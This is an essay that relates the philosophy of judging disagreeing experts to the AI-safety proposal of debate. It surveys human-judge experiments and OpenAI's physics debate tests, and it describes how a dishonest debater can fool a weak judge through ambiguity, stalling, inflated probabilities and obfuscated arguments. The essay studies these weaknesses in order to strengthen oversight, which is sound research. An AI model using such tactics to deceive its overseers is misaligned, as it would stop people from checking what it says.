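# Argumentative Skill as Evidence of Expertise and the Obfuscated Arguments Problem

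## How non-experts judge those who know more, and what AI debate is

A layperson who hears two better-informed people disagree has to decide which of them, if either, to believe, and usually cannot check what they say. Patients given conflicting medical opinions and jurors hearing opposing expert witnesses are in this position. The problem belongs to social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies what people learn from one another. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a person can tell a real doctor from an impostor. Since 2018 the problem has also come up in research on artificial intelligence, where one proposal for supervising systems that know more than their supervisors is to have two of them argue before a human judge.

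There are two worries about deciding who is right by watching an argument. Philosophers have raised the worry that the winner may have won through skill at arguing, in which case the judge learns little about who knows more. Researchers who tried out the AI debate proposal with human debaters raised the other, that a dishonest debater may be able to build an argument with a flaw nobody can locate, so that an honest opponent of equal ability cannot refute it.

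### Choosing between two experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), gave the problem its modern form. He defines an expert as someone with many true beliefs in some field and the skills to apply them to new questions. Thomas Grundmann, in a later chapter also titled *Experts*, points out that reputation can differ from competence, as it does for charlatans and unrecognized geniuses. Grundmann also counts the Indian mathematician Ramanujan as an expert, although Ramanujan found correct solutions to hard problems without having proofs of them. Someone like that would be worth believing even though they would be easy to beat in an argument.

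Goldman calls the person who must decide the novice, and AI researchers call this person the judge. His *novice/two-experts problem* is whether, and on what basis, the judge can justifiably trust one person who claims expertise over another on the question at hand. A justified reason to give one side more credence is enough, even if it falls short of outright belief. Goldman also assumes that the judge remains a novice, lacking the time, money or ability to learn the field before deciding.

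Scientists can assess other scientists more easily than the judge can, because they can compare a colleague's claims with their own opinions on the subject and adjust their trust accordingly. The judge has either no opinions in the field or too little confidence in them to settle a dispute between people who have studied it. The judge may still be able to decide whom to trust. Goldman compares the judge to a juror who did not see the crime and hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good each witness's eyesight is. It is less clear what the equivalent checks would be for people who claim knowledge of a subject.

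The obvious thing to try is listening to the experts' reasons, and Goldman divides the statements they make into two kinds. *Esoteric* statements belong to the field of expertise, and the judge cannot check their truth from personal knowledge. The judge may not know the vocabulary, or may understand the statement and still be unable to assess it. *Exoteric* statements lie outside the field, and the judge may be able to check them, at once or later. If two geologists argue before a town council about the safety of a dam site, "this fault last moved 9,000 years ago" is esoteric for the council, while "the town had an earthquake in 1952" is exoteric.

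Goldman presumes that esoteric statements make up a large part of an expert's argument. The judge is also poorly placed to assess how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion, which is often what the experts dispute. So the judge can seldom reach a conclusion by following the argument for it. The judge may still infer indirectly, from how well someone argued, that this person probably knows more.

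John Hardwig, in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), had taken a bleaker view. He believed countless things, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, without having any evidence for them himself. He argued that such a belief can still be rational if the layperson has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for it, even if the layperson could not do the research, assess it or understand it. He held that a layperson may raise objections but must let the expert decide whether they are any good, and that being rational sometimes means declining to think for oneself. He allowed exceptions where the expert is biased or lying. When experts disagree, he thought a layperson who cannot rank them and defer to the best must either suspend belief or believe on some admittedly nonrational basis.

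According to Goldman, a 1991 paper by Hardwig first calls trust in experts "at least partially blind" and then drops the qualifier. Goldman takes "blind" to imply that such trust cannot be rationally justified. He disputes this, because a judge who lacks both experts' reasons may still have reasons to think that one expert's are better. Miller and Freiman's *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour* describes other critics who answer Hardwig in much the same way. It also describes Miller's defense of Hardwig, which is that scientists sometimes announce discoveries on defective evidence, and the people who hear the announcement cannot tell these cases from those with sound evidence. Still, Hardwig and Goldman seem closer than the word "blind" suggests. Hardwig lets laypeople consult other experts and watch for bias, and Goldman claims only that better reasons are possible, not that they are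 easy to get.

Goldman lists five places where the judge might look for them:

- the arguments that the two experts give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts with one side or the other
- appraisals of the two by "meta-experts," including the appraisals behind formal credentials
- evidence of the experts' interests and biases on the question
- the experts' track records

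### Supervising AI by debate

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods that let a weaker supervisor reliably judge the work of a stronger AI system. Such methods are needed because developers often train AI systems by having people rate outputs and then making highly rated outputs more likely. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that raters who cannot tell true outputs from false ones will train a system merely to sound truthful.

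In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a game as the remedy. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human who may know far less than either system reads the exchange and decides which one gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the verdict serves as the reward in training. After training, users can take a system's opening answer without holding the debate. In the original design, each system may defend any answer, even the same one as its opponent. Experimenters often assign the sides instead, so that an honest debater defends the correct answer and a dishonest debater defends an incorrect one.

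Both debaters can be copies of a single network that plays against itself, as in the training of the strongest Go programs. This keeps them matched in ability, which Irving and colleagues thought necessary because a debater that is too strong might tell lies the other cannot refute. But the two copies also have the same credentials, track record and interest in winning, so Goldman's judge has little besides the arguments to tell them apart.

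The statements can be short because the debaters follow only one line of disagreement, down to something the judge can check. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She must divide her total, and says that 15 lie below 50 and 11 from 50 to 99. These add up to her false total, so at least one of them must be wrong. Bob picks the upper range. Alice divides it into 6 from 50 to 74 and 5 from 75 to 99, and Bob picks the second of these. After at most seven divisions, Alice is defending a claim about a single number, say that 91 is prime. The judge divides 91 by 7, gets 13, and Bob wins. The judge needed only some addition and one division to decide, and did not have to count the primes.

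*AI safety via debate* also considers a less clear-cut case, a proof thousands of pages long in mathematics the judge has never seen. The argument might come down to an inference about "free functors" and "left adjoints." If both debaters accept the premises and one of them rejects a conclusion that plainly follows, a judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see the mistake. In Goldman's terms, the sentences are all esoteric, but the judge can check the step that connects them. Irving and colleagues expected readers to be uneasy about this, and asked, among other things, whether a debater could make a statement that looks logical but contains a hidden flaw without the opponent pointing it out.

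They also compared the judge to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur cannot evaluate the moves, but can see who won and infer that the winner is probably the better player. This comparison perhaps illustrates the worry about skill better than they intended, since the amateur learns which player is more skilled.

The paper's one formal experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels of each image. When those pixels were chosen at random, it identified 59.4% of the digits correctly. Two debaters then took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit declared in advance. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time, or 74.4% when its opponent didn't have to commit to one false digit. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them, so the result is weak evidence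 about arguments in words, where a debater can also assert falsehoods.

In later experiments, Michael and colleagues introduced *consultancy* as a baseline for debate. A single adviser argues for one of two answers, chosen at random, and replies to the judge's questions. The adviser is therefore right half the time. The researchers doubled the adviser's length limits so that each round contained as much argument as a round of debate. The comparison is meant to isolate what an opponent adds. They describe consultancy as a worst case of training on human ratings. It also resembles ordinary use of a model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same structural position as the judge.

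Comparing debate with consultancy may make debate look better than it is, because an adviser told to lie half the time can be worse than the advisers people really have. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, therefore let the adviser defend its own answer.

### The original hope and its assumption

The central claim of the 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues is that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If so, telling the truth is the best way to win, and training should push a system towards it. Irving and colleagues said that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda from the same year, asked whether the claim holds for statements that are not easy to fact-check, and whether people can judge accurately when the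 debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

The main theoretical support came from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Replace the human judge with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question *q*. On its own, *H* can answer only questions that are easy to compute. If one system may hand it a supporting statement *x*, it can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, the class known as NP. Adding an opponent who replies with a statement *y* gives the formula

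∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*),

which holds when there is some *x* that Alice can say such that *H* sides with her whatever *y* Bob says back. Every further round adds another "there is" or "for all." With polynomially many rounds the debate reaches PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. The theorem in the 2018 paper is that for any problem in this class there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play yields the right answer.

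The theorem assumes optimal play, meaning that debaters always find a winning statement when one exists. The formula asserts only that such a statement exists. Irving and colleagues therefore gave the debaters unlimited computation, and they presented the result as an analogy. In *Debate update*, Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano explain that nobody expected real systems to meet this assumption. The hope was that trained systems would represent problems compactly enough to unpack the right part of a huge argument for the judge.

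The prime-counting game shows why the assumption matters. Bob wins only if he knows, at every division, which part of Alice's count is false. Below 100, he can count the primes himself. For numbers up to 200 binary digits long, the debate would still take only about 200 divisions, but the best counting method cited in the 2018 paper needs on the order of 2¹⁰⁰ steps. With ordinary resources, Bob might have good reason to think the total is wrong but no idea which half to challenge. An *obfuscated argument*, as Barnes and Christiano use the term, is one that both debaters know is flawed but in which neither can find the flaw.

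Both worries are that a judge who watches two parties argue may side with the wrong one. The worry about skill is that the better arguer may win without being better informed. The worry about obfuscated arguments is that an honest debater can lose to them despite knowing the right answer and arguing as well as the opponent. The question is whether the two worries still describe the same failure.

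## What winning an argument shows about expertise

Goldman thinks a judge can sometimes tell which of two experts knows more by watching them argue. He does not claim that whoever wins a debate is probably right. His claim depends on what counts as winning, and he excludes much of what an audience would count as winning. Philosophers since Plato have doubted that an ignorant audience can tell even who knows more. Courts give a further reason for doubt, because lawyers pay experts to help them win.

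### Goldman's case for trusting the winner

According to Goldman, an argument can give the judge reason to believe its conclusion in two ways. In *direct argumentative justification*, the judge gains good reason to accept the premises and to think that they support the conclusion, and believes the conclusion for those reasons. It doesn't matter who made the argument. In the prime-counting game, the judge who divides 91 by 7 has this kind of justification for rejecting Alice's claim, and would have it even if a stranger had suggested the division.

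In *indirect argumentative justification*, the judge infers from how the experts argued that one of them has more expertise, and therefore that this expert's conclusion is probably correct. The judge may be unable to say whether any of that expert's premises is true.

Suppose the two geologists before the town council disagree about whether the fault under the dam site is still active. He says it is not, because the sediment across it lies undisturbed. She replies that this sediment is too young to show anything. She then says the rock beneath the site is porous, and he changes the subject. All evening, she answers every point he makes, while he answers none of hers. The council can see this even though it cannot tell whether the sediment is too young or whether porous rock matters. Goldman calls this kind of advantage *dialectical superiority* and takes it as a sign, though not a conclusive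 one, that she has more information about the subject, a better method for using it, or both.

A judge who infers expertise from performance is making an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best account for what happened. Her knowing more would account for it, but so would several other things. He may have found the point about porous rock too silly to answer, or she may have had a month to prepare while he had a day. The council can rule out some of these by giving both geologists the same notice and by asking him why he didn't reply. It is harder to rule out that she is simply more practised at arguing.

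Goldman says that dialectical superiority means more than greater debating skill. A quick, smooth reply may suggest that an expert has already thought the objection through, but he calls quickness and smoothness "problematic indicators" because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can appear better informed than they are. He therefore considers the proper use of indirect justification a very delicate matter.

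Debating skill still affects the debate, though, even when the definition leaves it out. A practised debater knows that an unanswered point looks bad, so he replies to every one. Goldman writes of "ostensible" rebuttals because the judge can count the replies but can't assess their quality. The council may therefore be unable to tell an expert's good rebuttal from a debater's hollow one.

Goldman defines experts partly by their having many true beliefs, but someone who knows more geology than her opponent can still be wrong about a particular dam. Goldman also separates a field's *primary* questions, which its researchers mainly want to answer, from its *secondary* questions, which concern the existing evidence and arguments and what prominent researchers make of them. He allows that a person might count as an expert in a weak sense by mastering the secondary questions while being largely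 wrong about the primary ones. Such a person would probably do very well in a debate, because they would recognize each of their opponent's points and know the usual replies. Dialectical superiority therefore seems to be better evidence that someone knows the literature than that they are right about the primary questions.

A judge can sometimes do more than count replies. In a 1998 article on scientific testimony in court, the legal philosopher Scott Brewer looked for ways a non-expert could reasonably come to defer to an expert. *Expert Authority And Ad Verecundiam Arguments* (2010), a conference paper on appeals to authority, summarizes four of them. The non-expert may understand enough of the argument to assess it, may hold it to general standards of reasoning, may assess the expert's demeanor, or may look at credentials, which Brewer considered the most reliable route. General standards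 let even a layperson see that an argument is unreliable if the expert contradicts herself or confuses causing a harm with failing to prevent it. So when one geologist accuses the other of a contradiction, the council can check whether there is one. This helps the council spot a muddled expert, but it helps much less against someone whose position is consistent but false.

### How much a win is worth

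An illustrative example, with invented numbers, gives an idea of how much a judge could learn. The judge starts with no view about which of two speakers is the better expert, so each has a 50% chance. One of them is Carol. If she is the better expert, she wins the argument with probability 0.7. If she is the worse one, she still wins with probability 0.4. Both figures describe Carol, so they need not add up to 1. That they add up to slightly more means that she is a somewhat better debater than her opponent. When Carol wins, the probability that she is the better expert becomes

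(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.35 / 0.55 ≈ 0.64.

How much the judge should update depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Carol's win has a ratio of 0.7 / 0.4, or 1.75. If the ratio were 1, the judge would stay at 50% however impressive the win had been.

The judge mainly wants to know who is right. Suppose that the speakers defend opposite answers, exactly one of which is correct, and that the better expert is right 80% of the time. The probability that Carol is right is then

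0.64 × 0.8 + 0.36 × 0.2 ≈ 0.58.

Suppose Carol now gets coaching that doesn't improve her chance of winning if she is the better expert, but raises it to 0.65 if she is the worse one.

| | Carol wins if she is the better expert | Carol wins if she is the worse expert | Likelihood ratio | After a win: she is the better expert | After a win: she is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without coaching | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.75 | 64% | 58% |
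| With coaching | 0.70 | 0.65 | 1.08 | 52% | 51% |

With coaching, her win is almost no evidence that she is the better expert. A judge who knows about the coaching will stay undecided. A judge who doesn't know will still think there is a 64% chance that she is the better expert, which is worse than being undecided.

Carol's losses are more informative than her wins, because a good debater is less likely to lose for lack of debating skill. If she loses without coaching, the probability that she is the better expert drops 17 points, from 50% to 33%, whereas a win raises it by 14 points. A judge who knows that one side argues unusually well can therefore still learn something from the debate if that side loses.

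Even if the judge knew for certain who was the better expert, they would be only 80% confident in the conclusion. If the speakers were so evenly matched that the better one was right only 60% of the time, an uncoached win would make the judge about 53% confident. *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* challenges the step from being an expert to being right more generally. It cites evidence that expert judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgments, or even than chance, and that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as everyone else. If that held for the question at hand, the 80% would shrink towards 50%, and the judge would learn nothing about the answer from Carol's win, even if it identified the better expert perfectly. This can hardly hold for everything experts say, since a geologist is much more reliable than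 a passer-by at naming a common rock. But when two experts disagree in public, it is usually about something uncertain.

The example also assumes that being right gives Carol no advantage in the argument beyond her expertise. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, as Irving and colleagues hoped, then winning is evidence that the winner's answer is right, even when both speakers are equally knowledgeable.

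A real judge does not have these numbers. To find out how often the worse expert wins, someone would have to collect past arguments in which the right answer later became known. That amounts to checking track records, and a judge who can do that may not need the debate.

### The sceptical case

Plato's *Gorgias* contains an early version of the objection. Gorgias, a teacher of rhetoric, says he has persuaded patients to accept medicine or surgery when his brother, a doctor, could not. He adds that if an orator and a doctor argued before an assembly over which of them should be appointed doctor, the assembly would choose the orator. Socrates gets him to agree that this works only on people who know nothing about medicine, since an orator would hardly be more convincing than a doctor to an audience of doctors. Socrates concludes that a person without knowledge is more persuasive to an ignorant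 audience than a person who has it.

The judge is an audience of this kind. If Gorgias was right about assemblies, the likelihood ratio in such contests is below 1, and a judge who understood this should take the loser to be the doctor. But when Gorgias visited the patients, he was arguing for what the doctor had prescribed. His skill helped good advice win there, though it would have helped bad advice too.

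In the *Charmides*, Socrates argues that testing a supposed doctor requires examining whether what he says about health and disease is true and whether what he does about them is right, which only someone who knows medicine can do. Grundmann makes a similar objection to Goldman. Laypeople can observe how readily someone raises and answers objections and how quickly they reply, but a quack may do all this as well as a genuine expert, or better. If only good objections and correct answers counted, dialectical performance would be a reliable sign of expertise, but probably only an expert could assess it. Grundmann doubts that dialectical performance has any substantial weight for a layperson.

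Grundmann is surely right that laypeople cannot apply the stricter standard, but it does not quite follow that the looser one is worthless. The fact that a quack can win shows only that the worse expert's chance of winning is above zero. In Carol's case that chance was 0.4, and her win still carried some information. To show that winning is worthless as evidence, Grundmann would need to show that quacks win about as often as real experts. How often quacks win probably depends on the setting and on whether anyone has prepared them.

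Goldman reports Brewer's point that demeanor is an especially untrustworthy guide to expertise where there is a lucrative market for it, as in the days of the sophists and in adversarial legal systems. This gives a reason to expect people with a convincing manner to win often in those settings, whether or not they are experts. A lawyer who needs an expert witness can look for one who is confident and clear under questioning, and can pay for rehearsals. Witnesses who look uneasy do not get hired again. Among people whom nobody has selected or coached, calmness may well go with knowledge, because those who know a subject have less to fear from questions about it. But both witnesses in a trial are calm by the time a jury sees them, and if one is noticeably calmer, the reason may be that the client spent more on finding and preparing that witness.

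The same thing can happen to any sign that people are rewarded for displaying. A speaker who gains by winning has reason to look for the easiest way to win. Sometimes the easiest way is to learn the subject, and then the reward makes winning a better sign of knowledge. But a degree in toxicology takes years, while rehearsing answers to the ten most likely questions takes a few afternoons. The worse expert also gains more from rehearsal, since the better one could have answered many of the questions anyway. This is why the coaching in Carol's example raised the lower of her two chances and left the higher one unchanged. Training by AI debate also rewards wins, so it gives the debaters the same incentive, and experiments with AI systems have tested the effects.

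Dialectical superiority may be harder to fake than demeanor. A witness who has learned to look calm can do so whatever the question, but each answer has to fit the question asked. If the judge cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, however, the answer only has to seem to fit.

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans have more faith in laypeople. *Expert Authority And Ad Verecundiam Arguments* summarizes their view that people in Western societies have enough social skill to judge many technical claims correctly without technical knowledge. Laypeople look at whether the person making the claim has the right scientific demeanor, a suitable place in the social networks of scientists, and no strong political or financial interests. Collins and Evans's examples are astrology, the moon landings and cold fusion, which seem rather favorable to their view. Few working scientists defend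 astrology, so a person's place among scientists is nearly enough to judge the claim. That test is less useful in a lawsuit, where each side can usually find someone with a university post.

*Expertise on Trial*, by the legal scholar James Dillon (2018), opens with a case adapted from one that reached the US Supreme Court in 1997. An electrician who smokes heavily has lung cancer and blames it on polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), chemicals he was exposed to at work. Most scientists do not believe that PCBs cause lung cancer in humans, but two professors of medicine with national reputations support his claim. According to Dillon, most of the scholarship on the question finds that judges and jurors cannot work out the scientific truth from such testimony and fall back on heuristics and stereotypes. He proposes that the federal courts employ their own scientific experts, which would take part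 of the decision away from novices.

In *No Need to Toss a Coin*, Ribeiro reviews the proposals of Goldman, Brewer and the philosopher Ward Jones and reaches a milder conclusion, that no criterion or set of criteria will let a non-expert decide rationally in every case of conflicting testimony. His reason is that the reliability of testimony works differently in different kinds of case. This fits the arithmetic above better than blanket trust or blanket doubt. Winning an argument can be some evidence of expertise at a council meeting with two unprepared geologists, but almost none in a trial with two professional witnesses.

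### Experiments with human speakers and lay judges

One could test Goldman's idea directly by having people who differ in expertise argue with each other, asking laypeople which of them knows more, and measuring how often the laypeople are right. The best-known experiments on how laypeople respond to experts don't do this, but they do show what laypeople infer from arguments and when hearing arguments helps them.

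People do seem to infer expertise from arguments, whether or not they should. Reimer, Mata and Stoecklin (2004), in *The Use of Heuristics in Persuasion*, gave 97 psychology students in Basel a made-up magazine article about the credit requirements of their own degree. Some read six strong arguments for a change and others six weak ones. The article introduced its author either as a psychology student finishing a master's degree or as a younger chemistry student. Asked afterwards how well the author knew the regulations, on a scale from −4 to +4, the readers gave these average ratings:

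| | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology student | 1.84 | 0.02 |
| Chemistry student | 0.96 | −0.50 |

A chemistry student with good arguments thus seemed more expert than a psychology student with poor ones. Reimer and colleagues point to the same pattern in an experiment that Richard Petty and colleagues published in 1981. Students heard a case for compulsory final exams and were told that it came from either a high-school class or a commission led by a Princeton professor. The strength of the arguments affected how qualified the students thought the author was, and it mattered much more than the author's description, even though they were asked to disregard how they felt about what the author had said.

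Goldman's indirect route has a further step, from the speaker's expertise to the conclusion, and the Basel study offers some evidence that people reason this way. Readers who thought better of the arguments also liked the proposal better, and how expert they thought the author was accounted for a small part of this link. When Reimer and colleagues took perceived expertise into account, the standardized coefficient for argument quality fell only from 0.60 to 0.54, so most of the effect was direct. The data are correlational, and the researchers say that other causal explanations could fit them. The effect through expertise looked somewhat stronger among readers who considered themselves poorly informed, as one would expect, but this difference was not statistically reliable when the researchers used the full range of self-ratings.

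None of this shows that the inference is a good one. There was no real author, and the researchers randomly matched descriptions with arguments, so a reader who judged the chemistry student an expert because of the arguments was relying on something unconnected to what the author had studied. The students may also have been able to assess the arguments for themselves, since these concerned their own degree and included points such as job prospects and a long walk to the anatomy department.

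In the 1973 "Dr. Fox" study, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor with no expertise to lecture on mathematical game theory and medical education. They introduced him as Dr. Myron Fox, an authority on the subject, and had coached him to fill his talk and his answers to questions with double talk, invented words and contradictions. The 55 people who heard him, live or on videotape, were mostly educators and mental health professionals, and they rated the lecture favorably on the whole. The result supports the sceptics who question whether a speaker's manner is evidence of expertise, and it casts some doubt on Brewer's suggestion that laypeople can catch an expert who contradicts himself. But the study had no comparison lecture by a real authority, the audience had no reason for suspicion, and nobody was there to argue with Dr. Fox. A game theorist who challenged him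 might have quickly exposed his ignorance.

A mock-jury experiment did include an attack on a bad argument. Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, divided 192 students into 32 juries of six, which heard a recorded trial about whether PCBs had caused a worker's colon cancer. Each side's expert described a study on rats. One study had a control group, realistic doses and peer review, and the other had none of these. The researchers gave the experts similar credentials and fees, and varied which side had the better study. All jurors heard lawyers question both experts about their credentials, pay and how often they testified. Half also heard a lawyer expose the flaws in the weaker study.

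Exposing the flaws modestly improved jurors' judgments. The researchers combined each juror's verdict and confidence into a score from 1 to 22, where 22 meant complete confidence in the verdict that fitted the better study. After deliberation, jurors who had heard about the flaws averaged 17.5 and those who had not averaged 16.5, a difference that was reliable in the researchers' statistical model. The effect on the weaker expert's credibility was clearer. Jurors who had heard about the flaws gave it an average of 3.5 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.4 among the others. Discussion also made the jurors who had heard about the flaws more accurate. In the other juries, it may have made members who did not much enjoy thinking hard, as measured by a questionnaire weeks earlier, less accurate.

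This is close to Goldman's example, because one expert's evidence drew objections and the other's did not. The jurors who noticed this ended up nearer the truth. But Salerno and colleagues made sure the objections were sound. They did not test the case that worries the sceptics, in which a lawyer raises confident but mistaken objections to the better study. The flaws were also easy to explain. Anyone can see why a study needs a control group once someone points it out, so much of the improvement may have come from jurors assessing the evidence directly.

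The jurors' discussions give mixed support to the claim that laypeople rely on heuristics. Most of their comments about the experts (80%) were about the substance of the testimony, and only 14% were about matters such as credentials, pay or manner of speaking. Yet only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the verdict that fitted the better study. The others agreed on the wrong verdict or failed to agree within half an hour.

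Among juries that had heard about the flaws, members who already favored the better study were more persuasive when they mixed in comments on credentials and pay. Their juries were also more likely to reach the right verdict, though this result was only barely significant. Members who favored the weaker study became less persuasive when they made such comments. Salerno and colleagues had made sure that credentials and pay had nothing to do with the quality of either study, so some jurors seem to have come to the right view for a bad reason, like the patients who took their medicine because Gorgias talked them into it. It would be risky to count on this happening in general.

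The experiment closest to a debate in which one side lies used math problems. Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, gave students 60 seconds to choose between two answers to each of a series of questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. A correct choice earned 50 cents, a wrong one cost 50 cents, and a blank cost nothing. Before each question, two other students, chosen at random, saw the correct answer and acted as experts. One earned 50 cents for every listener who chose correctly, and the other earned 50 cents for every listener who chose wrongly. The listeners knew that one expert was on their side and one was not, but not which was which. They could not see the experts or hear their voices, so they could not judge them by demeanor, credentials or reputation.

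In the simplest version, each expert could only recommend "a" or "b." In another, the experts exchanged reasons over three turns each, and the listeners read the transcript. The experts could write their own reasons or pick from a list that contained both correct and incorrect ones. The table gives the estimated earnings per problem. "Weaker" listeners had math scores below the group median, and "hard" problems are those that fewer than half of the students answered correctly on their own.

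| | Weaker listeners | Stronger listeners | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experts | $0.09 | $0.16 | $0.29 | $0.02 |
| Bare recommendations | $0.07 | $0.19 | $0.25 | $0.13 |
| Exchange of reasons | $0.27 | $0.34 | $0.45 | $0.12 |

For a listener who answers every question, 7 cents corresponds to being right about 57% of the time and 27 cents to about 77%. Weaker listeners thus gained a good deal from hearing reasons. Boudreau and McCubbins say that exchanging reasons closed the gap between weaker and stronger listeners, but this is doubtful. The estimated gap was 7 cents, the same as when students worked alone. It stopped being statistically significant only because the estimate was less precise. When the experts had to pay a dollar each time they gave a reason, the estimated gap was 11 cents.

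The improvement supports the view that laypeople can learn from an argument between better-informed people, even when one of the arguers is trying to mislead them. It does not support Goldman's *indirect* route. Both experts had seen the correct answer, so they were equally well informed about it, and a listener who inferred that the more convincing one knew more would have been mistaken. The listeners probably followed some of the reasoning and noticed where it went wrong, which is direct justification. The "weaker" listeners were weak only in relative terms, with scores between the 27th and the 87th percentile nationally, and many of them could presumably follow a short piece of algebra once they saw it.

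On the hard problems, the listeners earned 12 cents when the experts could give reasons and 13 cents when they could say only "a" or "b." The reasons did not help even though the honest expert knew the correct answer and had three chances to explain it. Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that the reasons were too difficult for most listeners, or that the experts ended up accusing each other of lying. Fining the experts one dollar for a false recommendation helped much more than three rounds of argument on these problems, where the listeners most needed help. They earned 36 cents under that rule, although an expert could make as much as $5.50 by misleading a typical group. Other rules had uneven results. When the recommendations were checked half the time, without a fine, the listeners lost 9 cents per hard problem.

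## How obfuscated arguments defeat an equally able opponent

In the math experiment, the honest expert had seen the correct answer but may not always have been able to say where the other expert's reasoning went wrong. Barnes and Christiano ran into a severe form of this difficulty while trying to make AI debate work with people. They wanted rules under which the honest side would nearly always win, and they found ways to counter one dishonest trick after another, but one remained that they could not counter.

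### The physics debates

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe how a team at OpenAI tested debate in the second half of 2019, with people standing in for the AI systems. The team took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little calculation but easily mislead. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing.

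The researchers wanted questions that the debaters could answer reliably and that attentive judges often got wrong. They also wanted the debaters to understand the answer. A question about slinkies caused trouble because nobody on the team could easily explain what happens, even though videos showed it.

The researchers wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. The first debates, in which people wrote whatever they liked, were unreliable even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. For the later work, which Barnes and Christiano reported in December 2020, the researchers recruited judges online and accepted only those who answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The judges were therefore careful readers who knew little physics, much like the novice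 in Goldman's problem.

### The tricks that new rules could stop

In the early debates, a dishonest debater could avoid the point. When one opponent asked what would happen if the density of the ice varied, the debater pretended not to understand and asked a different question. Debaters also often repeated the most persuasive parts of their case. In response, the researchers gave the debate a fixed structure. Each debater states a few short claims and may object to the other's claims. The next round deals with only one of these disputes, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

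This structure let a debater mislead by making several claims that were each true but together suggested something false. An opponent who had to attack a single claim could not point to a false one. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to each round about which answer the claims support when taken together. The honest debater can choose to argue about that instead.

Ambiguity was harder to deal with. One dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills out of the tub. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but water would spill only if the combined displacement of the ice and air increased, which it doesn't. The debater used "the iceberg" in whichever sense suited the claim being challenged.

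The remedy was *cross-examination*. With AI debaters, the system running the debate can save a copy of a debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, and the copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute. If the copy always gives the same meaning, the opponent attacks the part of the argument that this meaning makes false. If its answers vary, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction. Human debaters can't be copied, so the researchers approximated this with them, for instance by going back and replaying the debate when an answer surprised the other side.

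Two more rules dealt with stalling and exaggeration. A debater who wanted to choose the next point of dispute had to give up a little of their score, and regained it only by exposing a mistake. Debaters could also state probabilities. If a claim had a 98% chance of being true, a dishonest debater might put it at 99.99%. If the more confident debater won whenever the claim turned out true, exaggerating would win 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead used a scoring rule that penalized the rare failures so heavily that honest probabilities scored best on average.

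### A flaw that neither side can find

None of these rules stopped obfuscated arguments. Barnes had already come across one in 2019, in a debate about whether water squirts farther from one of two pipes. She played both sides, so they were evenly matched. She was sure that without friction the water would go equally far from both pipes, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that the pressure was higher in one pipe, so its water would go farther. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure that this was wrong, but she could not find the mistake.

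Barnes and Christiano give these conditions for an obfuscated argument:

- Both debaters know that the conclusion is false.
- A small number of flawed steps make the argument invalid.
- The argument has so many steps that a simple search, such as picking steps at random, is unlikely to turn up a flaw.
- Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

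An obfuscated argument succeeds because the opponent cannot find its flaw. Being too long for the judge to check is not enough, since Irving and colleagues designed AI debate for arguments of that kind. In the prime-counting game, the judge never has to check the whole count, provided that Bob knows which half to challenge each time. In an obfuscated argument, Bob doesn't know which part to challenge, though the judge's task is no harder than before. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a dishonest debater who breaks an easy question into hard subclaims, so that the opponent cannot find the flaw despite knowing that one exists. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) also defines the problem by what the opponent cannot efficiently refute. Length still matters because the debaters could check every step of a short argument.

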